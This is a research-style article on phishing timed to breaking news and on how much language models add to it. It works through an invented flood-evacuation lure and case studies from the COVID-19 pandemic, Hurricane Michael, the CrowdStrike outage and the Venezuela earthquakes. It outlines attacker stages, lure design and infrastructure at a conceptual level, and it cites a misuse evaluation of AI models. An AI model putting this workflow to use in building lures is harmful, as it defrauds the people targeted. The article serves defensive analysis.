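# Phishing timed to breaking news, and what language models add to it

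## How a news-timed attack works and where a language model could help

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to make people click a link, open a file, pay money or give up a password. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people into doing something harmful rather than breaking the software they use. Phishing messages arrive by email, text, social media and phone, and attackers often build them around current news, such as a pandemic, a storm, a war or an arrest. Action Fraud, the British police service for reporting fraud, has warned that scammers use current stories and big events to make their messages more believable. Attackers did this before chatbots existed, but language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can turn a news report into a fluent message within seconds, in many languages. It isn't obvious how much this adds to a method that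 already worked.

### A false evacuation notice

In an invented case, a river is about to burst its banks. The local news has covered little else since morning, and the county has told people on some streets to get ready to leave. That afternoon, an attacker posing as the county's emergency office emails 10,000 residents with the subject line "Evacuation order: check your zone". The email links to a page with the county's crest, which tells residents to sign in with their email address and password before six o'clock to see whether their street is on the list.

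The subject line and text are the lure, which tempts the reader to act. The pretext is the invented reason for the message, here that the emergency office is contacting households about their zones. The payload is what the link leads to. In this case it is a fake login page, which makes this credential phishing, but it could also be a malicious program disguised as an evacuation map.

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 recipients click the link, a click rate of 4%. If 100 of those 400 then type in a password, the attacker has access to 100 accounts, or 1% of recipients. Studies usually report the click rate because it is easy to count, but the attacker's gain depends on how many people give up their passwords.

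*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies of phishing text generated by language models, divides phishing content a little more finely. Besides the pretext, it identifies the action the reader is supposed to take (signing in), the cues that press the reader to comply (the six o'clock deadline) and the means of taking that action (the link). A language model can write all of the wording, but it cannot make the link lead anywhere.

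The flood notice contains nothing specific to any one reader. The attacker could instead have written by name to the engineer who runs the county's pumping stations and mentioned last month's inspection. That would be spear phishing. *Phishing* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines it as phishing that targets a specific individual, company or industry. Adding details of this kind is called personalisation. *Phishing*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that criminals find many such details on social media and other public pages.

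### From the event to the stolen password

Researchers divide fraud campaigns into stages in different ways. One workable list for a news-timed campaign is: choose the event, write the lure, find recipients, prepare a domain and a payload, send the messages, and use whatever data or access they yield. The order is loose, and an attacker may well have completed some of the later stages months before the event.

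After choosing an event, the attacker has to choose an angle on it. A phishing message about a flood could use evacuation zones, relief payments, missing relatives or charity appeals. Attackers may use AI to research their targets and develop pretexts before they write anything, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Generate Content*. For a mass mailing, this probably saves little effort, since anyone who watches the local news can think of an evacuation notice.

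A model most obviously saves work in writing. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) repeats a figure from earlier studies that a model can draft a convincing spear-phishing email in five minutes, while a human team needs several hours. That comparison overstates the model's advantage in the flood case, because much of the labour in spear phishing goes into learning about the target, whereas someone faking an evacuation notice can copy the county's genuine one almost word for word. But a model's ability to translate helps a good deal when an attacker abroad would otherwise have to hire a translator or send something clumsy. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that maps attackers' methods, describes the use of AI to translate messages into a target's native language and to imitate the style of a sender the target trusts.

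To find recipients for the mass mailing, the attacker needs a list of addresses, which a language model does not have. Targeting the pumping engineer instead requires reading profiles, staff pages and council minutes, and a model can do much of that reading.

The attacker then needs a web page and a domain, the name in a website's address. *Hijacking headlines*, Lipson's article for the consumer group Which?, reports that fraudsters often need only minutes to copy the site of an organisation in the news. AI tools can make this already quick step faster. KnowBe4's *Threat Actors Are Increasingly Abusing Generative AI Tools for Phishing* reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used an AI site builder to make a website from a brief description in about 60 seconds, though such pages lacked the design elements a criminal would use to imitate a particular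 brand. That is a real shortcoming for the flood attacker, who needs the county's crest and colours.

Domains are a harder constraint, because security firms put known phishing domains on blocklists and the attacker has to keep replacing them. Push Security's *Mass domain registration* describes attackers who register names in bulk ahead of time, hijack legitimate owners' domains or pick up expired ones, and it attributes 500,000 registrations to a single gang. A model can suggest plausible names, but somebody still has to register them and their replacements.

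Sending the messages also takes resources that good prose can't replace. Those listed in MITRE ATT&CK include rented servers, networks of hijacked computers, bulk-mail services and compromised email accounts, with access to AI tools as a separate item. If a flood notice comes from a county employee's compromised account, a recipient who already trusts that person may trust the notice too, even if it contains a typing error.

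Finally, the attacker uses the stolen passwords to sign in to the 100 accounts and look for bank details, or sells the access to a broker. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, notes in its overview of phishing that stolen passwords often lead to ransomware, programs that lock an organisation's files until it pays.

### Why news works as a pretext

In most phishing, the attacker has to invent a plausible reason for writing. A message about an unpaid invoice puzzles a reader who has ordered nothing. But on the afternoon of a flood, residents already expect to hear from the county, so the news supplies most of the pretext.

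There is a way to put rough numbers on this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a method for rating how hard a phishing email is for people to detect, meant for organisations that send their own staff simulated phishing as training. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, set out its two halves. One is a count of visible cues, such as a suspicious address or a generic greeting. The other, "premise alignment", measures how well the story fits the reader's situation. The rater gives five elements an even score from 0 to 8 and combines them like this:

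premise alignment = workplace process + workplace relevance + current events + fear of not clicking − training and warnings

A total of 18 or more counts as strong, 11 to 17 as medium, and 10 or less as weak.

Say the flood notice goes to the staff of a company in the threatened town, which sometimes forwards emergency messages by email. Reasonable scores might be 4 for process, 2 for relevance, 8 for current events, 8 for fear of not clicking and 4 for training. That makes 18, a strong alignment. Send the identical email in a dry spring and current events drops to 0, fear of not clicking to perhaps 2, and the total to 4. The wording hasn't changed at all. (The scores are invented, and two of the five elements concern the workplace, so the scale fits household recipients less well.)

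Suppose the notice has ten cues on the same scale, five of them spelling mistakes. If a language model removes the mistakes, the email moves from the "some cues" band to the "few cues" band. With a medium alignment, that would raise its rating from moderately difficult to very difficult to detect. With a strong alignment, the email was already rated very difficult, so its rating doesn't change. This suggests that the link to the flood may make the email hard to detect even without careful writing, though the bands are too coarse to prove that clean spelling is useless in a news lure.

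People also look for information after a news event, and new sites appear to meet that demand. The World Economic Forum's *Why cybercrime spikes in times of global crisis* reports figures from the security company CUJO AI on the weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. Traffic to sites that claimed to organise aid for either side tripled, and more than a third of all sites about the conflict were created after the attack. Some were legitimate, but others collected money in suspicious ways. A few of the new sites were unfinished, apparently because their makers thought it worth publishing them while attention was high.

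Urgency helps attackers too. *How Cybercriminals Use Breaking News for Phishing Attacks*, a post by the security vendor LevelBlue, adds trust in authorities, curiosity and fear to what attackers exploit. A fake evacuation notice has nearly all of these without embellishment, because a genuine one would also be urgent, official and frightening.

A single lure can fit thousands of readers without any personal details, as happened on a vast scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, the best-measured example. But the lure only works for a short time. After a flood, for example, the river goes down, the county warns people about fake notices, and by the next morning the same email looks odd.

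### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply attackers work with a language model than they would without one. We usually can't observe how they would have done without it, so the cleanest way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework, which describes studies that compare a group with access to a model to a group without it.

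How much a language model adds depends on what the attacker would use without it. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) used a baseline that stood in for an ordinary web search. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave 14 models long sequences of requests about romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Of the answers, 67.5% were refusals or offered no more than basic search results, and 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use in an attack. Overall, 5.6% of answers contained material ready for use or better, but the figure was 22.5% among models without their safety training. Mai and colleagues concluded that the models added relatively little through information. Newer models have since superseded the ones they tested, and none of the three scenarios depended on breaking news,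 where an attacker may care less about learning something new than about saving time.

For news-timed phishing it helps to keep four possible forms of uplift apart: speed, tailoring, volume and success.

Speed matters because the window is short. The natural measure is the time to first lure, the interval between an event and the first known lure that uses it. Suppose the flood attacker would need three hours to write and translate the notice, and another nine to arrange a domain, a page and accounts to send from. A model that cuts the writing to five minutes would reduce the total by about a quarter, from twelve hours to a little over nine. If the attacker already had the domain, page and accounts ready, the same model producing the same text would cut the total from three hours to five minutes.

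Tailoring means fitting a message to its reader, for example by using the right language, naming the right district, or mentioning an engineer's name and last inspection. It could matter a lot in spear phishing. It adds less to a mass mailing about a flood, because the event already makes the message relevant to everyone in the valley.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures the volume of attacks as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, divided by the same product in a world without useful AI. This is a good definition because it counts newcomers, such as the person who could never have written the notice in English. In the models, attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change, which the paper attributes partly to a lack of infrastructure and the risk of detection by the police.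 However, the phishing estimates come from a language model simulating security experts, using benchmarks of hacking tasks that do not test social engineering. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Success is the share of attempts that work. If a model's version of the flood notice yielded 150 passwords from 10,000 emails and the attacker's own version yielded 100 from the same number, the uplift in success would be 1.5. Measuring this uplift requires sending each version to a different but comparable group of recipients, and experiments on click rates have tried something similar.

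A well-written lure doesn't prove any of the four. An investigator who finds a flawless flood notice can't tell from the text who or what wrote it. MITRE ATT&CK notes that attackers write such material themselves, commission it or produce it with AI. They can also copy it from the county's own website. Even proof that a model wrote the notice wouldn't show how much the model helped, since it might have saved a fluent attacker an hour or made the whole campaign possible for one who couldn't write the language well. Good text also doesn't guarantee results. Chen and colleagues found that studies mostly judge whether a model's output looks like plausible phishing, and that fewer measure whether anyone clicks, pays or discloses anything. To credit the model with any of the 100 stolen passwords, the investigator would have to know how many the same attacker would have collected without it.

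## The COVID-19 pandemic: news-themed fraud before chatbots

The COVID-19 pandemic gives some idea of how attackers could exploit a large news event before the public had language models. They produced a great many pandemic lures as the virus spread across the world in early 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. It is less clear whether the total amount of phishing increased or attackers just adapted their usual phishing to the pandemic.

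### Twice as many victims, about as many sites

*Scam Pandemic* (Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed measurements. The team, mostly at Arizona State University, used eight kinds of records to track online fraud from January to May 2020. Some records came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of phishing, and from OpenPhish, a similar service.

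| Record | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| News reports and official warnings about pandemic scams | Google News | 756 |
| New domains with words such as "covid" in their names | RiskIQ, DomainTools, WhoisDS | 467,323 |
| Certificates for such domains, which let a site offer an encrypted connection | a public log run by Google | 17,699 |
| Reported phishing addresses | APWG, OpenPhish | 3,191,012 |
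| Source code of phishing pages | APWG | 49,306 |
| Phishing emails that users reported | a financial company | 387,251 |
| Victims' visits to phishing sites | the same company | undisclosed |
| Posts about the virus on criminal forums | Nulled, Cracked | 3,530 |

The visits are the most unusual of these. A fake login page often borrows images from the genuine site or passes the victim on to it afterwards, and both leave a trace in the genuine company's logs. The researchers matched these traces with known phishing addresses and counted each session once. By this count, 2.2 times as many people fell for phishing sites in March as in February, and 1.7 times as many in April. The March figure is the source of the study's headline number, that phishing traffic reached 220% of its earlier rate, which is a rise of 120%. A comparison with January gives almost the same ratios, even though the company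 usually sees extra phishing that month because of holiday shopping.

The same records make it very unlikely that pandemic lures caused the rise. Only 0.51% of the phishing sites in the company's data had any pandemic content, and only 0.02% of the emails, fewer than a hundred, mentioned COVID-19 in the subject or text. If ordinary phishing had stayed at its February level, pandemic pages would have needed more than half of all visits in March to account for the increase. Even if they made up 1% of sites by then, each would have had to draw over a hundred times as many people as an ordinary page.

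The number of phishing sites reported to APWG and OpenPhish did not rise significantly either. But more people reached ordinary phishing pages, which Bitaab and colleagues attribute to more spam sent to a population that was spending more time online. Elsewhere in the paper they credit lures that played on pandemic fears, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.51%. Both explanations could hold if worried, distracted people were easier to fool with a routine message about a blocked account, but the researchers had no way to measure this.

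The evidence that spam increased is also somewhat weak. Users reported 2.6 times as many phishing emails to the company in April as in February. But in March, when visits peaked, reports were up only 6%, so part of the April rise may come from people who had read the warnings by then.

These findings all describe one company, and the researchers acknowledge that its industry may skew the share of pandemic lures. An attacker imitating a financial brand already has a plausible pretext in the victim's account and doesn't need to mention the pandemic.

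### Test kits, relief payments and lockdown fines

The team found 255 distinct sites with pandemic content among the phishing pages and the entries in a public scam directory, and sorted the sites into four types.

Fraudsters set up fake donation pages. One copied a large organisation's donation portal and asked visitors to give to a "CDC Response to CoronaVirus" through a real but unrelated charity. It collected their passwords and card numbers but processed no donation.

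Fake shops offered masks and gloves when the big retailers had run short. Some displayed current case numbers to look legitimate, then sent shoddy goods, sent nothing or stole the buyer's login details. Other fake shops sold ordinary products but copied genuine retailers' pandemic notices or advertised free shipping.

The last type exploited events that the pandemic caused. The US government's relief payments reached people at different times, and those still waiting had a reason to look for information about them. Phishers posed as the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, and asked these people for their Social Security numbers or Dropbox passwords. One page carried a notice that it would expire in two days.

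Payments of this kind gave attackers a new pretext each time a government announced one. Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19*, paired British announcements with the scams that came after them:

| Announcement | Scam | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, with £60 fines (23 March) | Texts accusing people of breaking lockdown | 2 or 4 days (the paper gives two dates) |
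| Vouchers for free school meals (19 March) | Texts asking parents for bank details | 5 days |
| Financial help in the budget (11 March) | Texts promising relief, with a link to a fake government site | 9 days |
| Hardship fund to cut council tax (24 March) | Fake council tax rebates | 52 days |

The short intervals show that people working without chatbots could turn a policy into a lure within days. They are weaker evidence of how closely attackers followed the news. Lallie and colleagues call the link loose, and they found tax-rebate phishing already circulating before the budget, while the press was still speculating about it. Other scams, such as a "goodwill" payment of £250, matched no announcement. The government also announced something every few days that spring, so almost any scam would have appeared soon after an announcement.

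The writing was often poor. The text message about financial relief misspelled the word as "relieve", and an email in the name of the World Health Organization (WHO) told readers that "your life count". A language model would have corrected both errors, but nobody measured how many more people would have responded to the corrected messages.

Attackers had also found a simple way to adapt a lure to different countries. *Registrations Related to COVID-19* (Lloyd, 2021), a report for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, shows a set of nearly identical pages offering pandemic payments. Only the country and the currency changed, and each page led to a fake Facebook login. A template like this can do some of the adapting that a language model would do, at least for countries that share a language.

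### What the blocklists caught

Bitaab and colleagues compared the 467,323 pandemic-themed domains with four blocklists. Only 1,047 of the domains, or 0.22%, appeared on any of them.

They took this to mean that phishing was a small part of a much larger amount of fraud, partly because a separate list of legitimate pandemic sites included just 774 of the domains. But that list covered only sites that somebody had vetted, so a domain missing from it wasn't necessarily fraudulent. More than 465,000 domains were on neither list, possibly for very different reasons.

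Some were probably phishing sites that the lists had missed or not yet caught. Where the team could measure the delay, domains reached APWG's list an average of 3.6 days after registration, and OpenPhish's after 4.8. A fake evacuation notice would be useless to an attacker long before then, so blocking its link would come too late to help. The delay doesn't exactly measure how long victims went unprotected, though. An attacker may leave a domain idle for days after registering it, which makes the lists look slower than they were. On the other hand, the averages leave out every phishing site that nobody reported.

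APWG noted in the same spring that some phishing domains stayed up for months after someone had reported them to large hosting providers. Searching new registrations for "covid" names would also have missed many domains, since 44% of the 198 that APWG received for pandemic phishing had existed before 2020.

Many of the unlisted domains were harmless. For *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names* (2021), Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues collected 166,825 domains registered between December 2019 and September 2020 with "covid" or "corona" in the name. Fewer than half led to a working site. In a random sample of 10,000 that did, most were empty, broken, for sale or otherwise unfinished, and 42% had real content. Three people sorted 1,000 of the sites with content and judged that about 70% offered health information, maps, products or other things related to the pandemic. They worked mainly from screenshots,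 so a convincing fake mask shop would have passed as a useful site.

The same team ran its 10,000 sites through VirusTotal, a service that checks an address with many security scanners at once. At least one scanner flagged 6,362 of them, but a single scanner was responsible for 6,256 of those. Kawaoka and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to the keyword. When they required two scanners to agree, 357 sites remained, or roughly 4%. A blocklist based on keywords can catch more, but in a pandemic it would also block the sites of hospitals and test centres.

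Lloyd found a similar figure using a different method. Of 210,939 domains registered from May 2020 to August 2021, 6.1% had been reported at least once for phishing or malicious software, and there was strong evidence against 1.8%. The comparable figure from Kawaoka's team is 1.7% of the domains it started with, after scaling up the 357 suspicious sites to about 2,800 among all the working ones.

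That is still about eight times the 0.22% in *Scam Pandemic*. The studies used different lists and months, and the larger total in *Scam Pandemic* may partly explain the gap. *Scam Pandemic* counted 7,453 new pandemic domains a day in March and April 2020. Lloyd counted 2,951 a day in April, using a broader set of search words but not covering national domains such as .uk. Kawaoka's team warns that another published list of pandemic domains contained many false matches, and there may also be some here.

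Finally, many fraudulent sites, such as shops that took payment for masks and never sent them, didn't qualify for a phishing blocklist because they didn't steal passwords. By the time of the study, Americans had reported 54,813 pandemic-related scams to the Federal Trade Commission, with losses of $40.13 million, and online shopping was the most common complaint. Lloyd's project excluded such shops on principle and did not check whether the masks existed.

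So the 0.22% can't be used as a detection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the 467,323 domains were phishing sites.

### New attacks or a new theme

The largest number from this period comes from Google. In April 2020, Kumaran and Lugani reported in *Protecting businesses against cyber threats during COVID-19 and beyond* that Gmail had detected 18 million pandemic-related malware and phishing emails a day over the previous week. For comparison, they reported that Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing emails a day. The pandemic-related share of phishing was probably lower than the 18% these figures suggest, because the 18 million includes malware emails while the 100 million covers only phishing. Google also doesn't explain how it decided which emails were about the pandemic.

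Microsoft (2020) put the share much lower in the same month. It saw millions of malicious messages each day, of which about 60,000 had attachments or links related to COVID-19. That was less than 2% of the threats it tracked. The company said that attackers were changing their lures and that attacks had not surged.

Growth rates gave a very different impression. Unit 42 observed a 313% increase in pandemic-related phishing between January and February. In a June analysis, Microsoft found that pandemic-themed attacks rose eleven-fold in the week after 11 February, when the WHO named the disease. Both figures start from a very low base, since hardly anyone can have sent COVID-19 lures before the disease was much in the news. They show how fast the theme spread but do not measure the total number of attacks.

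Microsoft concluded in its June analysis that pandemic-themed attacks had replaced other attacks rather than adding to them. Over the several months it covered, themed attacks peaked in the first half of March, while total malware detections hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Pandemic-themed attacks made up less than 2% of the total, so even if every one had been an extra attack, the total would have risen by no more than about 2%, too little to distinguish from normal variation. The flat total rules out a general surge in malware, but it doesn't establish that each pandemic email replaced an email about something else.

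The attacks behind the lures provide better evidence. Microsoft saw known attackers reuse their servers and malware, including the widespread Emotet and Trickbot families, with new text. Kumaran and Lugani likewise wrote that many of the threats were existing campaigns updated for the pandemic. The criminal forums in *Scam Pandemic* offer limited support for the same conclusion. Of 144 discussions related to the virus, more than half concerned accounts for games, video sites and other services, many of them stolen, and only about one concerned phishing.

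Counts of phishing sites show much the same pattern. APWG detected 162,155 sites in the last quarter of 2019 and 165,772 in the first quarter of 2020. In the second quarter, the number fell by 11% to 146,994, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2020* (2020). The number of email campaigns that the public reported also stayed close to its usual level. However, APWG counts all emails with the same subject line in a month as one campaign, so an attacker who sent the same message to ten times as many people would not have changed the figure. The count could therefore have missed extra spam of the kind that Bitaab's team suspected.

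Phishing did increase in the third quarter, several months after the peak in themed attacks.

On balance, most pandemic phishing was old phishing with a new theme, but the same attackers with the same tools may well have caught more people because so many were anxious, at home and online. Microsoft wrote in April that phishing was succeeding more often, although it gave no numbers, and the doubling of victims at the financial company fits with that.

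The pandemic sets a high baseline for judging what language models add. Changing the theme of an existing campaign mostly means rewriting text, which a model does very quickly. But Microsoft counted at least one pandemic-themed attack in every country by the end of March 2020, so the rewriting does not seem to have delayed attackers for long. Later waves of themed messages, such as the 2026 surge in the Gulf region, raise the same question of whether anything increased besides the use of the theme.

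## Hurricanes, earthquakes and a software outage

The pandemic stayed in the news for months, so attackers had time to try one theme after another. A storm, an earthquake or a software failure gives them much less time. In three such cases, from 2018, 2024 and 2026, security firms recorded a lot about the lures but very little about what the attackers gained.

### Hurricane Michael, October 2018

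Hurricane Michael hit the Florida coast on 10 October 2018. *Hurricane Michael phishing schemes leverage Azure blob storage to rake in credentials*, a report by the email security firm Proofpoint, describes storm-themed messages with PDF attachments. One PDF carried the branding of Kentucky's transport agency, and another carried the branding of Virginia's. The file names included "emergency and recovery procurement", so the senders were probably targeting businesses that hoped for repair contracts.

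A link in each PDF led through two link-shortening services to a page that asked for the reader's email password in exchange for a document about the hurricane. Proofpoint found this notable because disaster phishing is more often used to collect donations or card numbers.

The three links that Proofpoint tracked received just over 500 clicks in total. That is few for a lure about a storm that led the national news, which suggests that good timing isn't enough. Proofpoint also calls the click rates low, but it doesn't report how many emails the attackers sent, and 500 clicks from 2,000 emails would be a very high rate. It doesn't report how many people entered a password either. If one in four of those who clicked did, as in the invented flood case, the attackers got about 125 accounts.

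The lure may have done badly because hardly anyone was expecting a procurement document from Kentucky, even though most people were following the hurricane. On the NIST scale, the email would score high for current events and low for workplace process and relevance.

The first lure arrived at most 19 days after the storm reached Florida, and possibly before. The emails must have gone out by 29 October, when Bonderud (2018) summarised Proofpoint's findings on an IBM blog. Proofpoint's list of phishing pages dates one of the three to 9 October, the day before landfall, but attackers could have used that page with a different lure at first.

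The attackers kept their fake login pages in Azure blob storage, a Microsoft service that rents out space for files. This was cheap, and it gave the pages addresses on a genuine Microsoft domain. Proofpoint had seen phishing pages there since August, and similar pages imitated Office 365, Dropbox and DocuSign. As with much pandemic phishing, the attackers seem to have added a new theme to an operation that was already running.

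### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, hospitals and government services. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, said the same morning that the outage was not an attack and referred customers to CrowdStrike for instructions.

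The first phishing lures appeared within hours. The outage began at around 1 a.m. US Eastern time, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CrowdStrike Falcon Outage Exploited for Social Engineering* (2024). Kroll's *Addressing The CrowdStrike Outage* describes a site with CrowdStrike's name in its address that was online that morning, displaying news of the outage and asking for donations by Bitcoin and PayPal. Britain's NCSC warned the same day that phishing about the outage had already increased.

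More elaborate lures followed over the next week. Cashman (2024), in *Managing Risk During the CrowdStrike Global Tech Outage*, kept a running log of them for the security firm Trellix:

| Date in the log | Lure | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | An archive posing as a CrowdStrike "hotfix", with notes in Spanish | Remcos, a program for controlling a computer remotely |
| 21 July | Emails to Israeli organisations with a link to a fake CrowdStrike installer | A wiper, which destroys files |
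| 22 July | A Word document posing as a recovery tool | A program that steals logins saved in web browsers |
| 23 July | An archive posing as an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software | Another program that steals information |
| 25 July | Domains that combined "CrowdStrike" with "gift card" | Probably a scam to get gift cards or personal details |

The gift card domains appeared soon after the press reported that CrowdStrike was offering gift cards to people who had helped with the recovery. Attackers were evidently still following the story six days in.

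CrowdStrike (2024) also heard of criminals who posed as its support team in emails to customers or as its staff in phone calls. Others claimed to be independent researchers with evidence of a cyberattack, or sold scripts that supposedly automated the repair.

These pretexts were strong because the victims needed instructions. The sender of a fake update normally has to convince people that something is wrong with their computer, but on 19 July the victims could already see that. The genuine repair was also awkward because staff had to start machines in a special mode, and needed a recovery key first if the disk was encrypted. A tool that promised to do all this in one click would have appealed to someone with hundreds of computers to fix and colleagues waiting.

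Many people searched online for help. Akamai's *Analyzing Malicious CrowdStrike Domains* (2024) found that several fraudulent domains contained words a victim would search for, such as "microsoft" and "bsod", short for the "blue screen of death" that Windows shows when it crashes. An attacker with such a site didn't need a list of email addresses. One fake repair page gave a plausible number of steps and named its files after CrowdStrike.

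The outage also undermined the usual advice to ignore unexpected updates. Reed points out in *The cyberattack cycle* that people who did need to update their systems might struggle to tell good advice from bad.

But a crashed computer can't run a fake repair tool, so the attackers had to get their programs onto machines that still worked. Reed reports that the makers of the Spanish archive offered it on a fake staff site for the bank BBVA, as a mandatory update to prevent connection errors. That gave people a reason to install it even if their computers were fine.

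The group behind the wiper was Handala, which Cashman describes as Iranian. The security firm Cyberint, cited in SC Media's *5 ways threat actors are taking advantage of the CrowdStrike outage*, calls it a pro-Hamas hacktivist group. Handala's emails carried a PDF with a link to the fake installer. According to ITPro's *Hackers are creating fake CrowdStrike recovery resources to trick businesses*, the wiper overwrote files with zeros and sent a report to its operators over Telegram.

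Handala had targeted Israeli organisations before, and the outage gave it a believable reason to send them software. Handala claimed responsibility for the attack, but the damage is unclear. Trellix's email filter blocked the attempts it detected, and Cashman doesn't name any organisation that lost data.

Counts of the domains vary widely. CrowdStrike listed 24 from the first day, Akamai found more than 180 registered between 19 and 21 July, and Trellix identified several hundred lookalike links. Akamai calls all the domains it found malicious, while CrowdStrike and Cashman note that some of theirs hosted nothing harmful, at least at the time. A few of the names, such as "crowdstrikedoomsday", look more like jokes than scams.

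Akamai did find good evidence against one site, which offered legal help with compensation claims under a real law firm's logo. The page contained a Facebook identifier that Akamai already knew to be malicious and that had once linked to a site offering businesses help with COVID-19. That older site led to about 40 others.

The accounts also include little information about harm. Akamai reports that the fraudulent sites received millions of views, but not how many visitors installed anything or lost money. Although ChatGPT had been public for well over a year by then, Akamai, Cashman and CrowdStrike do not attribute any of the lures to a language model.

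### The Venezuela earthquakes, June 2026

Two earthquakes of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela on the evening of 24 June 2026. By late the next day, the government had counted about 235 dead and 4,300 injured. Janetsky and Hughes (2026), in *Venezuelans hope online posts will bring news of missing after devastating earthquakes*, reported that independent online registries listed up to 40,000 missing people. About 8 million Venezuelans have left the country in recent years, and many of them could do little but search these sites. A woman in Madrid whose aunt and uncle were missing told the reporters she kept hoping for a fundraiser.

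Donation fraud exploits people's wish to help. The fraudster imitates or invents a charity, then asks for money. This requires no malware or fake login page, because the victim pays willingly. Victims may never find out, since donors don't expect to receive anything in return.

La Verdad's *Gobierno interino habilita página web para recibir donaciones por terremotos* (2026) reports that Venezuela's government opened its own page for international donations on 1 July, seven days after the earthquakes. This left plenty of room for new appeals in the first week.

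*Scammers race to cash in on Venezuelan earthquake disaster* (Cluley, 2026) summarises a search by WhoisXML API, a company that sells domain records, for new domains that referred to the disaster. The company found none in the three days before the earthquakes and 212 in the five days from 24 to 28 June. The first appeared on the day of the disaster, and 105 followed the next day. Of the 212 names, 110 referred to aid or donations, 52 to rescue and 12 to missing or affected people.

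Neither Cluley's article nor SC Media's *New websites referencing Venezuela earthquake pose online risks* (2026) gives a number of domains that WhoisXML API had shown to be malicious. According to both, some or many of the 212 may be legitimate. The research dates the first domain to the day of the earthquakes, but it doesn't establish how soon afterward the first lure appeared.

The researchers did have two reasons for suspicion. First, some of the sites asked for Bitcoin without verifiable proof that the money would reach victims. That is a good reason not to donate, but a sincere volunteer could have made the same kind of site. Second, 93% of the domains showed no personal contact details for their owners. This is weak evidence, because many registrars, the companies that sell domains, hide such details by default. Venezuelans may also have had reason to stay anonymous, since their government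 had blocked X and the messaging app Signal in 2024.

The registrations were spread over 28 registrars, and the researchers found no single operator behind them. This makes one big criminal campaign less likely, but the pattern is equally consistent with many small frauds and many small charities.

That AI was used in this donation fraud is an assumption. PolySwarm's *When Disaster Strikes, Cybercriminals Follow* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the domain research, warns that AI makes disaster-themed fraud quicker to set up and more convincing, but gives no example from Venezuela.

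People used AI to make false material about the earthquakes in Venezuela. Two days after the earthquakes, Navarro Sorolla (2026) reported for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, in *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela*, on fake scenes of collapsing buildings and recreated victims. RTVE presented these as disinformation, not as appeals for money, but AI-generated images can also be used in such appeals. The security firm Trend Micro shows one from a fraudulent appeal after an earthquake in Turkey.

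US federal and state authorities warned the public about fraudulent appeals on 30 June, according to EFE's *Refuerzan las alertas por estafas relacionadas con las donaciones para Venezuela* (2026), but it isn't known how much money donors lost. Forbes México's *EU refuerza alertas por estafas ligadas con donaciones a Venezuela* (2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission figure of about $200 million a year, which covers all charity scams against Americans.

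### Watching new domains

Security firms search newly registered domains because a name can reveal a fraud before anyone receives a message. Asad (2026), in *Monthly Insights Radar*, counted 9.79 million new domains in May 2026, or about 316,000 a day.

Analysts first choose search words. DomainTools' *Scams and Malicious Domains Emerging from Breaking News* (2025) used an AI system to pick out major news events and suggest words that scammers might put in a domain or page title. Analysts can then compare the number of matches after an event with the number in the days before it, as WhoisXML API did.

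Someone then has to examine the matches. PolySwarm recommends checking what each site displays, how it takes payment, where it is hosted, and whether it shares a certificate or an icon with known fraudulent sites. Only this step can separate a fake charity from a real one, and it takes far longer than the search.

Checking a charity appeal is easiest when the fraudster has borrowed a well-known name. After the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, Trend Micro's *Cybercriminals exploit the Moroccan tragedy in new scam campaign* exposed a domain that used the name of the French Red Cross and sent visitors to a site selling supposed relief equipment. DomainTools found sites that claimed to collect for the American Red Cross after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. In such cases, an investigator can ask the charity. An unknown group with a new site is much harder to check, whether or not it is honest.

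A count made before these checks will usually overstate the number of attacks. BforeAI's *Threat Advisory* (2026) gives an example from January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The firm judged 829 related domains suspicious, but over 60% of them were for sale, parked or under construction. That leaves at most about 330 working sites, and many of the campaigns BforeAI described were shops selling merchandise about the capture. Its list of frequent keywords also includes "venezia", the Italian name for Venice, so some of the domains may have had no connection to Venezuela.

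Rates from other research give only a very rough idea of how many of the 212 earthquake domains were malicious. Interisle Consulting Group's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026) found that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of the domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. At that rate, about 21 of the 212 would be malicious. Lloyd found strong evidence against 1.8% of pandemic domains, a rate that would give about four. Neither rate was measured on earthquake appeals, and blocklists may miss fake charities, as they missed many fake shops during the pandemic.

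A registration count is most useful as a list of sites to investigate. Donors instead need a list of organisations they can trust, which takes time to compile. *Donar Seguro ofrece directorio para enviar ayuda confiable a Venezuela* (Brand, 2026) described a new directory of 37 vetted relief efforts on 20 July, almost four weeks after the earthquakes.

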